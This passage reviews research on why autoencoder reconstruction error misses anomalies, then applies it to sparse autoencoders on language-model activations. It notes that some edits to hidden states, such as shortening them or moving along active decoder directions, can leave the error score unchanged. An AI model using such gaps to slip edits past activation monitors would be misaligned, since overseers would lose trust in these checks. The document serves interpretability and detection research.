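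If $Jv = v$, the error stops changing. If $Jv = 0.98v$, the error grows by at most 0.02 per unit of distance, so a point 10 units further out has an error at most 0.2 larger. Training can easily produce a $J$ like this, because the hidden units active just beyond the data are often the ones that reconstruct the outermost training examples.

Bouman and Heskes have proved only for one simple dataset that trained networks behave this way. They conjecture that it happens more widely and support this with experiments. They trained small autoencoders with one latent dimension on points in a plane, drawn from one cluster, two clusters or a noisy parabola. The ReLU networks reconstructed some areas well outside the data almost perfectly. For the single cluster, the error in such an area was lower than in much of the region the normal data occupied. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs,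 largely removed the failure beyond the edge of the data, but the sigmoid network trained on two clusters still had a band of low error between them.

The researchers then trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent dimensions on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of latent codes into images and passed each image back through the autoencoder. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 8.47. When they trained a network on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while normal digits had errors of at least 1.61.

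These images came from a deliberate search among the decoder's outputs, so we can't tell from them how often an ordinary anomaly would escape detection. The failures also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some regions of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. One region with few training examples contained slanted 1s, which the autoencoder should reconstruct well. Bouman and Heskes conclude that an autoencoder can appear to work well and still miss obvious anomalies, and that we can't tell from normal data alone whether it will. They recommend searching for such failures before relying on an autoencoder.

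### What the training loss leaves out

The three autoencoders for the segment showed that training on normal data can leave the error on other inputs undetermined. This happens because the loss, $L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ell(x)]$, averages the error $\ell(x)$ over the data distribution $p$, so a point where $p$ is zero contributes nothing. The error at such a point depends on the architecture, the initial weights and whatever the network learned in order to reconstruct the data.

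An autoencoder can reconstruct some abnormal inputs well because its decoder is smooth. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one latent variable on two separate clusters of data. Its decoder traced a continuous curve through both clusters, so the curve also crossed the gap between them, and some points in the gap had smaller reconstruction errors than some training points.

Another reason is that an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct the parts of an input separately. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and tested it on digits with the top or bottom half erased. Reconstruction error detected these with an AUC of 0.523, barely better than guessing. For images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another, the AUC was 0.761. The network seems to have learned strokes and curves without learning which combinations make a digit. It failed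 to reconstruct a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned to copy every input.

Some digits missing from training are also hard to detect because the autoencoder can build them from parts of the digits it was trained on. A 4 laid over a 7, for example, looks rather like a 9. When one digit was left out of training, the AUC for detecting it was 0.537 for 9s and only 0.131 for 1s. In a separate set of runs without 9s, the AUC fell from 0.825 with 8 latents to 0.506 with 64, apparently because a larger code makes it easier to combine familiar parts in new ways.

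Making the code smaller does not reliably prevent an autoencoder from reconstructing abnormal inputs well. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) tried to detect a hypothetical kind of particle jet that would contain dark matter. The researchers described each jet, a spray of particles from a collision, with eight numbers and trained an autoencoder on simulated jets from known processes involving top quarks. Its AUC was close to 0.5 with six latents and similar with five, four, three or two. The AUC was higher early in training and fell as the error on normal jets continued to shrink, so the autoencoder with the lowest training error was not the best detector.

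### Short activations have small errors

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) is the study closest to the case of hidden states. Zhou reconstructed the activations in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier instead of the images themselves. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and the abnormal inputs came from other image collections.

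Plain reconstruction error failed badly. The AUC was 0.367 for cropped images from one collection, TinyImageNet, and 0.075 for cropped images from another, LSUN. The explanation involves the length of the activations. Within a region where a ReLU autoencoder is linear, its reconstruction is $\Gamma x + B$ for a fixed matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $B$, so

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \|I - \Gamma\|\,\|x\| + \|B\|$$

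This upper limit is lower for shorter activations. The classifier tended to produce shorter activations for unfamiliar images, so those activations had small errors even when the reconstruction was poor relative to their length. Dividing each error by the activation's length raised the two AUCs to 0.986 and 0.981.

An edit that shortens a hidden state could lower its raw error for the same reason. Dividing the error by the hidden state's length can hide edits that only stretch it. If the autoencoder has no bias terms, doubling the hidden state doubles both the reconstruction and the error, so the relative error stays the same.

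### Checking the code as well as the error

If some abnormal inputs have small errors but unusual codes, a detector can measure both. Denouden and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. For a code $z$, with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance of the training codes,

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

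In the earlier example, the data is spread evenly along a segment from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. The PCA code of a point is its first coordinate, and the training codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.577. The point $(5, 0)$ has no reconstruction error, but the Mahalanobis distance of its code is about 8.7, compared with at most 1.73 for the training points.

Denouden and colleagues added the two scores after dividing each by its standard deviation on normal data. With zeros as the normal digit and 16 latents, the AUC rose from 0.979 to 0.995. At the code size that worked best for plain error, the combined score was better for eight of the ten digits, including 8, where the AUC rose from 0.778 to 0.836. This suggests that many of the well-reconstructed digits did have unusual codes, which gives some support to their explanation.

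Using Mahalanobis distance takes little extra computation, but it can make the score worse. With fives as the normal digit, the AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.802, and with zeros and 512 latents it fell from 0.848 to 0.773. Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the training codes form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If they form a ring or two separate clusters, the mean lies in the empty space in the middle, and a code at the mean has a distance of zero. An abnormal input could therefore have both a low reconstruction error and a code that looks normal. Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances in the code are a reliable remedy for a similar reason. Their abnormal images included one from the border between two digit classes.

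### Restricting the code

Another approach is to control which codes normal inputs produce. Zhou argues that reconstruction error is a valid score when the input's code is one that normal inputs produce and the decoder can rebuild normal inputs from their codes. If training squeezes the normal codes into a small, known region until they fill it, a code outside the region suggests that the input is abnormal. An abnormal input whose code falls inside the region should still have a large error, because the decoder should turn that code into something normal.

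The two conditions conflict, because a smaller region holds less information about the input. In the basic version of Zhou's detector, the AUC depended heavily on how strongly training restricted the code, and choosing the best strength would require abnormal examples. Zhou reduced this problem by adding decoders that each undo a single layer of the encoder, and the AUC for the cropped TinyImageNet images reached 0.994. The method also needed very confident predictions from the classifier, so Zhou trained the classifier without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78% to 77% in one classifier and from 77% to 72% in another.

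Variational autoencoders are a more common way to restrict the code. They add noise to the codes during training and pull them towards a standard Gaussian distribution. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, this improved the average AUC for missing digits from 0.677 to 0.839, but it hardly helped with photographs.

### Raising the error outside the data

Yoon and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their normalised autoencoder treats reconstruction error as an energy, so that a lower error means a higher probability density:

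$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\, e^{-\ell(x)/T}, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(x)\big] + T \log \Omega$$

The constant $T$ controls how sharply the density falls as the error rises. Dividing by $\Omega$, the total of $e^{-\ell(x)/T}$ over all possible inputs, makes the density add up to 1. Low error anywhere, including far from the data, increases $\Omega$ and therefore the loss.

We cannot compute $\Omega$ directly for images, but we can estimate its gradient. Each training step lowers the error of real examples and raises the error of samples drawn from $p_\theta$. Suppose there are only three possible inputs, with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 2, and only the first occurs in the data. With $T = 1$, their probabilities are about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. Training will therefore often sample the second input and raise its error, but will seldom sample the third, whose error is already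 large.

An ordinary linear autoencoder with at least as many latents as input dimensions can copy its input. Yoon and colleagues show that, for data with mean zero, the normalised version instead learns a Gaussian with the covariance of the data. Its error is $T/2$ times the squared Mahalanobis distance of the input. For example, if the data have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and $T = 2$, the error is 4 at the point $(4, 0)$ and 64 at $(0, 4)$.

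The table gives AUCs from Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The first two columns of results are for autoencoders trained with one digit left out, and the other two are for an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Autoencoder | Missing digit, average over all ten | Missing digit 1 | Photographs of house numbers | Plain grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.677 | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.006 |
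| Denoising | 0.731 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.001 |
| Variational, scored by error | 0.839 | 0.391 | 0.191 | 0.002 |
| Normalised | 0.955 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.963 |

The ordinary autoencoder almost always reconstructed a plain grey image better than a photograph, presumably because a grey image has so little detail to reconstruct. The denoising autoencoder did no better on this test, perhaps because the abnormal images are much farther from normal images than the noisy images it was trained on.

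The normalised autoencoder has a related weakness, because its training can only raise the error of samples reached by a random walk that tends towards lower error. When the walks started from training examples, the average AUC for missing digits was 0.679, almost the same as for an ordinary autoencoder. The figure of 0.955 came from starting the walks at decoder outputs, which are more likely to include distant inputs with low error.

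The walks make training slow. Each update involves dozens of steps, and one pass through MNIST took 10 minutes on a single graphics processor, so the 50 passes after ordinary pre-training took about eight hours. Scoring an input afterwards takes no more computation than usual. The method doesn't always improve detection. In shorter runs with 9s missing, the normalised autoencoder had a lower AUC than the ordinary one with 8 latents (0.723 against 0.825), but a much higher AUC with 32 (0.926 against 0.525).

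The CMS Collaboration had more trouble with this method. The loss can keep falling if the errors of the sampled inputs keep rising, and in their experiment the errors of both real and sampled jets eventually grew without limit. A modified loss prevented this, but later in training the region of low error spread beyond the data and detection got worse. This didn't show up in the loss, which compared only the average errors of real and sampled jets, because those averages still matched.

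The CMS Collaboration's solution compares the positions of the real examples and the samples using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one group would have to move to coincide with the other. Suppose the real examples are at 0 and 1 on a line, the samples are at 0 and 5, and every reconstruction error is 0.1. The average errors are equal, but the Wasserstein distance is 2, because one of the two samples has to move by 4. Training to minimise this distance was stable. Where the ordinary autoencoder's AUC had been near 0.5, the collaboration report good detection for all the hypothetical jets they tested, at least as good as with the normalised autoencoder.

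This version can take up to ten times as long to train, mostly because of the distance calculation. It may also be hard to use on hidden states. For data that spread through $d$ dimensions, the error in estimating the distance from $n$ samples shrinks only about as fast as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error takes $2^8$, or 256, times as many samples for jets described by eight numbers, and $2^{4096}$ times as many for activations described by 4,096 numbers. Activations that lie near a lower-dimensional manifold might need far fewer. The CMS Collaboration suggests an approximation that needs less computation, which averages distances along single directions.

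### Which failures could affect a sparse autoencoder?

Researchers still use plain reconstruction error, but with more caution than in the early work. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) include it among eight detectors for faults in AI agents that learn by trial and error, but warn that an expressive autoencoder can reconstruct some abnormal inputs with low error and that the score is not a calibrated probability of abnormality. Outlier reconstruction is now well established, though how often it happens depends on the data, the network and the kind of anomaly. None of the experiments above used an SAE or scored edited hidden states, so applying their results to SAEs requires looking at what causes each failure.

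An autoencoder with one latent and a continuous decoder can cover two clusters only if its outputs also trace a curve through the gap between them. An SAE can give each cluster its own latents, so it doesn't need such a curve. It might still reconstruct the midpoint by activating both sets of latents at half strength, if its thresholds and sparsity limit allow this. Checking a grid of latent values for failures is easy with two latents but impossible with 65,536.

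Either kind of autoencoder can have low reconstruction error on inputs far from the data. The matrix $J$ can preserve at most as many independent directions as there are latents, or active latents in an SAE. If 50 latents are active and the activation has 4,096 dimensions, an edit in a random direction would almost certainly change the error, but an edit along the decoder direction of an active latent might not. Different activations use different latents, so the directions that leave the error unchanged vary between activations.

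For an SAE, the greater danger is probably that it will reconstruct unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts well, because its decoder allows many combinations of latents that never occur on real text. On MNIST, this failure appeared in autoencoders with large codes and was much weaker in those with small ones.

Sparsity helps prevent plain copying, which Yoon and colleagues observed in an ordinary autoencoder with three latents for two-dimensional data. The effect of length does not require a bottleneck. Zhou's upper limit holds for any locally linear autoencoder, including an SAE.

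## Why can swapping in a reconstruction do more harm than random noise of equal size?

Reconstruction error measures the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, but not the direction. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, March 2024) found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can disturb a language model several times more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Later work traced much of the difference to the kind of random noise Gurnee used, but also found that errors of the same length can have very different effects.

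### Reconstructions against random points

Gurnee used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 768-dimensional activations. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, 32 times the activation's dimension. The text consisted of 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens.

For one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced every activation $x$ with its reconstruction $x_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ and measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the replacement. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each $x$ with a random point $x_\epsilon$ at the same distance:

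$$\|x_\epsilon - x\|_2 = \|x_{\mathrm{SAE}} - x\|_2 = \epsilon$$

The direction from $x$ to $x_\epsilon$ was equally likely to be any direction in the space, so this was an isotropic random perturbation.

At every layer, the average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with reconstructions as with noise. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference did not come from a few extreme tokens. The predictions also became less accurate on average. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the actual next token, rose two to four times as much with reconstructions as with noise.

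The difference was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7, so at some layers the reconstruction was slightly less disruptive than noise. Gurnee had expected this, because an attention output is only one layer's contribution, while replacing the residual stream replaces the sum of everything the earlier layers have produced.

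A reader who ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and another small model, Pythia-70M, reported an exception in a comment on the post. In GPT-2's first attention layer, random noise had a very large effect. The reader matched the angle between the original and the changed activation rather than the distance, and used larger changes, so the two results may not conflict.

### Lost length and accumulated errors

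The higher KL may have come from reconstructions being too short, since the penalty on active latents tends to shrink them. Gurnee tested this by rescaling each original activation to the length of its reconstruction, and the KL divergence was almost zero. This makes sense for GPT-2, whose layers rescale each activation to a standard length before using it.

Gurnee also stretched the reconstructions back to the original length, and the KL divergence rose slightly. Stretching a vector that points in the wrong direction can move it further from its target. Suppose the original has length 1 and the reconstruction points 30 degrees away from it. The error is smallest, at 0.5, when the reconstruction has length 0.87. Stretching it to length 1 raises the error to about 0.52.

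Another possible explanation was that the SAE makes similar errors on many tokens, and these add up when attention combines information from those tokens, whereas independent random errors partly cancel. For example, the average of 100 identical errors of length 1 also has length 1, while the average of 100 independent random errors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.1.

To check whether accumulated errors caused the difference, Gurnee made the replacement only at the 32nd token of each sequence and measured the effect on that token and the ones after it. Every kind of replacement now had less effect, but the reconstruction's KL divergence at the 32nd token was still more than twice that of noise. The same was true at the next token for every layer except layer 11. Accumulated errors therefore can't explain most of the difference.

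### Variation between tokens

We can't estimate the effect of one reconstruction by multiplying the effect of noise by the average ratio of three, because the ratio varies widely between tokens. For single tokens at position 48 in their sequences, Gurnee compared the layer-6 reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions caused about as much KL divergence as the random points, and many others caused far more.

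It is hard to predict which tokens will have bad reconstructions. The difference in harm between reconstruction and noise tended to be larger when the reconstruction pointed further away from the original, and it varied with position in the text. The best predictor Gurnee found was the same token's difference at other layers, so some tokens are consistently hard for SAEs to represent in a way that preserves the model's predictions.

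The tokens with the largest average differences looked rare, but across all tokens the correlation between average difference and token frequency was about zero. Gurnee explained that averages for rare tokens come from few examples, so they are more likely to be extreme in either direction. A ranking of the highest averages will therefore contain many rare tokens even if rarity has no effect.

### How much of the noise reaches the directions that matter

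Gurnee was unsure why the reconstructions did so badly, and suggested that isotropic noise might be a poor comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary within only 500 of them, and the model mostly ignores the rest. An SAE's error would probably lie within those 500. Random noise would spread over all 1,000, so about half of its squared length would have little effect.

A standard approximation makes this more precise. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation,

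$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. The formula starts with a squared term because KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and cannot be negative. For isotropic noise of length $\epsilon$ in $n$ dimensions, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big] \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n}\, \mathrm{tr}(F)$$

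The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(F)$, is the sum of the sensitivities in $n$ perpendicular directions, so $\mathrm{tr}(F)/n$ is the average sensitivity, including directions the model is insensitive to. If the model were equally sensitive to half of the directions and insensitive to the rest, an error confined to the sensitive half would produce twice the KL divergence of isotropic noise of equal size. In the same way, ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 would arise if the model were sensitive to about 45% and 22% of the directions. Real sensitivity varies more gradually, and the formula holds only for small changes, but this simple case shows that ratios like Gurnee's don't require anything strange about the reconstructions.

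### Noise that resembles real activations

Lee and Heimersheim (October 2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with noise that follows the spread of real activations. They generated two random vectors, $a_1$ and $a_2$, from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and moved $x$ along the difference between them:

$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha\, \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\|a_1 - a_2\|}$$

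$\alpha$ sets the length of the change. They call this covariance-matched perturbation a "cov-random mixture". Their "real mixture" uses the same formula, but $a_1$ and $a_2$ are actual activations chosen at random from other places in the text.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the standard deviation in the first is nine times that in the second, and changing the coordinates by $u$ and $v$ gives a KL divergence of $0.1u^2 + 0.01v^2$. An isotropic perturbation of length 1 has, on average, half of its squared length in each coordinate, so its average KL divergence is 0.055. A covariance-matched perturbation of length 1 has, on average, nine tenths of its squared length in the first coordinate, so its average is 0.091. The covariance-matched perturbation has more effect because the model is more sensitive in the direction where activations vary more. The same seems true of GPT-2 small,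 since the cov-random mixture changed its predictions considerably more than isotropic noise of the same length.

Earlier, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had also generated random activations with a realistic covariance, but had moved $x$ directly towards one of them. The direction was $a - x$, which contains the negative of the original activation. After a fraction $s$ of the journey, the activation is

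$$x + s(a - x) = (1 - s)\,x + s\,a$$

Moving $x$ halfway toward another activation removes half of the original. A mixture adds something to $x$ and isn't designed to remove any of it. An SAE's error doesn't necessarily subtract the original activation either, so Lee and Heimersheim argue that mixtures are the fairer comparison.

At layer 6, moving towards another activation had a larger effect than the corresponding mixture, whether the other activation was real or randomly generated. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving towards a real activation changes the output sooner than moving towards a random one, which seemed to show that the model responds especially strongly to directions that represent concepts. With mixtures, though, real and random activations gave almost the same results. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its finding.

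Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed that reconstructions change GPT-2 small's predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same size. But the average KL divergence for either mixture was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions than isotropic noise was. At layer 6, the cov-random mixture had nearly the same KL divergence as the reconstructions for SAEs with various values of L0.

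The agreement was not as good at every layer. Lee's longer online write-up of the experiments reports that the reconstructions had a higher KL divergence than the cov-random mixture at some layers and a lower one at others. The reason could lie in the SAEs, in the random activations or in particular layers of GPT-2. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) summarises the later work as finding that Gurnee's effect disappears, which is about right for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

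Lee and Heimersheim also compared averages, so their result doesn't explain why some reconstructions are so much worse than others. Covariance describes only the overall spread of the activations. If the activations form separate clusters, as Lee and Heimersheim think likely, a normal distribution with the same covariance will still generate vectors in the gaps between them.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the equal-size comparison on a larger model, or with the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs that have since become common. The ratios of 2.2 to 4.5, and the finding that they shrink with better noise, therefore come only from GPT-2 small. Experiments on larger models have tested related questions, especially how the effect of a change depends on its size and direction.

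### Activation plateaus

Real activations often have a plateau around them, a region where small changes barely affect the output, so the effect of a change does not always grow smoothly with its length. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations at the start of GPT-2 small's second layer in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. At that angle, the activation has moved by $2\sin(20°)$, or about 68%, of its own length. They found no plateau when they started from a randomly generated activation.

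Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because of superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts' directions then have to overlap, so each active concept slightly affects the values the model reads for others. The model would need to ignore these small disturbances to compute reliably. A commenter on their report suggested a simpler explanation, that a model that predicts text well should not change its answer after every small variation in the input, whether or not it uses superposition.

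*Activation Plateaus* (2025) reports that when an activation is moved gradually from its value for one input to its value for another, the later layers may hardly respond for most of the way (a plateau) and then change rapidly somewhere in the middle. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak et al., 2024) reports that the regions of little change are much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly linear. Two errors of the same length could therefore have very different effects if only one of them reaches the edge of a plateau, which may be one reason for the wide variation between tokens in Gurnee's data.

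Plateaus also appear in larger models, and their width depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B. They changed activations at an early layer and measured the response near the end of the network. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive.

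They then tested whether a model is more sensitive to the direction of a single concept than to a mixture of two. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which the response passes a threshold when they rotate an activation towards each direction separately. If $\alpha$ is the corresponding angle for a mixture, and $\varphi$ describes the proportions of the mixture, their model is

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

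Mixing the directions gives no extra protection if $p = 2$, but if $p$ is larger, the mixture has to go further before the response passes the threshold. The average $p$ was 2.42 for directions that separate two concepts, such as male and female, and 2.28 for decoder directions from a Gemma Scope SAE. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for averaged differences between unrelated real activations.

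These differences are consistent but small. When the two directions are equally sensitive and $\varphi$ is 45 degrees, the formula gives

$$\sin\alpha = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}\, \sin\alpha_1$$

With $p = 2.28$, an even mixture of two decoder directions needs only about 4% more sideways movement than either direction alone. The researchers suspect that the true value of $p$ is larger, because their directions probably match the model's concepts only roughly. In a small artificial network whose concepts they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the correct ones.

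### Large errors with little effect

An SAE can also have a large reconstruction error and hardly change the output. Dan Braun and colleagues designed end-to-end SAEs to do well on the model's predictions instead of on the activation itself. In simplified form, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_{\mathrm{SAE}}) + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the model's prediction after the reconstruction has replaced the activation. Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to be close to the original. If the later layers give the same output for two very different activations, the SAE is free to return either. Another version of the design also penalises differences between the activations in later layers, which makes it less likely that the model reaches the same prediction by a different route.

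Lee and Heimersheim tested both versions of end-to-end SAEs at layer 6. These SAEs' reconstructions tended to be further from the original than those of ordinary SAEs but had a much lower KL divergence. When the researchers lengthened the error vectors, the KL divergence for ordinary SAEs stayed close to that of the cov-random mixture at every length, whereas for end-to-end SAEs it remained low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82, so an activation can move more than half that distance along the end-to-end SAEs' error directions with little effect.

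Lee suspects that the SAE trained only on KL divergence does this by using parts of activation space outside the usual region. Its decoder directions also affected the output less than those of the other SAEs at a similar L0, which would make sense if they pointed more evenly in all directions. The explanation is a conjecture, since low sensitivity doesn't prove that a state is off-manifold.

Reconstruction error from an end-to-end SAE is a poor way to judge edits. The error is already large for ordinary activations, and it falls mostly in directions that the training loss did not penalize. An edit could change the error in those directions without changing the output.

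### Off-manifold or a different plausible state?

A reconstruction that strongly changes the output may be off-manifold, so that the later layers receive an input unlike anything in training. Or it may have moved in directions the model uses, towards an activation that would be normal for slightly different text. For example, an SAE might lose the information that the subject of a sentence is plural. The reconstruction of "The keys on the table" could then resemble a normal activation for "The key on the table", and the model would predict "is" instead of "are".

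A commenter on Gurnee's post argued for the latter explanation. Suppose later layers read an activation through its dot products with certain unit vectors and are unaffected by small changes in these values. In 768 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically changes any one dot product by only about 0.36, while an error of length 10 along one of the unit vectors changes its dot product by 10. If an SAE learns roughly the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors will lie along directions that the model reads. They would then be more disruptive than random noise because the SAE had learned something correct about the model.

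Gurnee found the argument sensible but too simple. If it were the whole explanation, nearly every reconstruction would be much worse than random noise, and random points would all have similar effects. In the test with 500 random points, many reconstructions were no worse than average.

Missing information could explain some of this variation. The penalty on active latents encourages an SAE to leave out anything that would take many latents to represent. Gurnee gives the example of a token's position in the text, which GPT-2 small represents in about 20 dimensions. An SAE would need about 20 active latents to reproduce it accurately, in addition to any that represent the token's meaning.

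An experiment on Gemma-2 2B gives more direct evidence of missing information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". When the researchers kept the SAE latents that mattered for this choice but replaced the residual-stream errors with their average, the model's performance collapsed. Restoring a narrow group of latents in later layers completely reversed the damage.

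In the discussion below the post, a reader asked whether the later layers had failed simply because they received an abnormal input. One of the researchers replied that this wouldn't explain why inserting the error vector from a sentence that needed the other form of the verb moved the model towards that form. The error therefore seemed to contain information about the sentence. The reader agreed that this weakened the abnormal-input explanation, though both explanations could be partly true. The researchers didn't compare the errors with noise of the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gurnee's ratios also apply to Gemma.

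Experiments with artificial activations give mixed evidence. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations built by combining SAE latents lack the plateaus found around real activations. This suggests that a combination of learned directions can still be an abnormal state. But the researchers chose the latents by their own rules, whereas in an SAE reconstruction the latents are selected to match a real activation.

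The same researchers also moved activations towards either another real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and recorded the step at which the later layers' response rose most steeply. The average step was 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for reconstructions and 52.5 for random activations. By this measure, reconstructions behaved almost like real activations, but the test isn't very sensitive. The movement covers most of the distance between two different activations, so a small error in the endpoint would have little effect on where the response rises.

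A large effect on the output doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations in Gemma-2-9B by 30 degrees towards a direction for poverty. Asked to continue a sentence about meeting someone, the model wrote about a man who had no money for food. This large change is also what one would expect if the model had moved to a coherent state about poverty. A small effect isn't decisive either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a plateau might itself come from later layers moving slightly off-manifold activations back to the manifold. Choosing between the explanations requires comparing reconstructions directly with ordinary activations.

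### Output change and harm

A large KL divergence also doesn't mean the prediction got worse. In the earlier example, the probabilities of two words changed from 50% each to 90% and 10%, which gave a KL divergence of about 0.51. If the word now at 90% is correct, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11. If the other word is correct, the loss rises to 2.30. The KL divergence is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which word is correct.

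*ScopeSAE* (2026) claims to have found the favourable case. Its SAE had nearly twice the normalised reconstruction error of a TopK SAE (0.24 against 0.13) and more than four times the KL divergence. Yet the model predicted the next token better with its reconstructions than with the original activations, as measured by a lower loss. The paper attributes this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help prediction. If that is right, the large error and KL divergence came from a change that improved the model's predictions. Gurnee's reconstructions raised the loss, so this explanation doesn't apply to them on average.

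Even a reconstruction that improves the model's predictions can be a problem for a researcher studying how the model normally works, because the reconstruction should preserve the model's mistakes too.

### Equal errors in edited states

Reconstruction error measures only the length of the error, not its direction, so two edited activations with the same reconstruction error can disturb the model by very different amounts. Suppose both have an error of 10. One error might lie along a direction that later layers hardly use, while the other might lie along a direction that represents the subject of the sentence and take the activation past the edge of a plateau.

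This also makes it risky to compare scores from different SAEs. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of ordinary SAEs to the same length, the errors from SAEs with a lower L0 had a larger effect. An error of a given size may therefore matter more if it comes from a sparser SAE.

Comparing an edit with random noise of equal size can help to judge whether the edit is unusually disruptive, but isotropic noise is too weak a baseline. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests, moving along the decoder direction of an inactive latent had a larger average effect than isotropic noise for every SAE, so adding almost any concept would look unusually disruptive by that comparison. Compared with the cov-random mixture, the same directions had a larger effect for some SAEs and a smaller one for others.

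The comparison also needs care when the edit goes through an SAE. Some methods encode an activation, change one latent and put the decoded result back into the model. The output then changes partly because of the edit and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. Passing the activation through the SAE without changing any latent measures the second effect. In Gurnee's experiment, that step alone changed the predictions more than isotropic noise did.

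## What makes the error large on ordinary activations?

SAEs reconstruct even ordinary activations imperfectly, and the error varies from token to token. An edited activation may therefore have a high reconstruction error because the original activation was already hard to reconstruct.

SAEs also have a high baseline error. Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and all but one had an FVU between 0.11 and 0.16. At an FVU of 0.15, a typical error is about 39% (the square root of 0.15) as long as a typical activation's distance from the mean. If an edit moves an activation by 10% of that distance, perpendicular to the existing error, and the SAE reproduces none of the change, the error rises from 0.387 to 0.400 of that distance, or about 3%. Ordinary variation between tokens could easily hide an increase of that size.

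The floor can be much higher than a low total FVU suggests, as it was for Gemma-2-2B. If the SAE reproduces one main direction almost perfectly, the FVU in the other directions is about $1/(1-w)$ times the total, where $w$ is the main direction's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 99.9%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for this model that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. The main direction's share is so large because of a few extremely large values at certain tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, these values appear mostly at the first token, and leaving that token out reduces the share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, the share is still 99.7% without the first token.

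### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tested how much of an SAE's error they could predict from the activation alone. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models. They dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the predictions on the other 97,000.

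Write $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ for the error vector. One regression predicted its squared length and the other predicted the vector itself:

$$\|e(x)\|_2^2 \approx a \cdot x + c, \qquad e(x) \approx Bx + b$$

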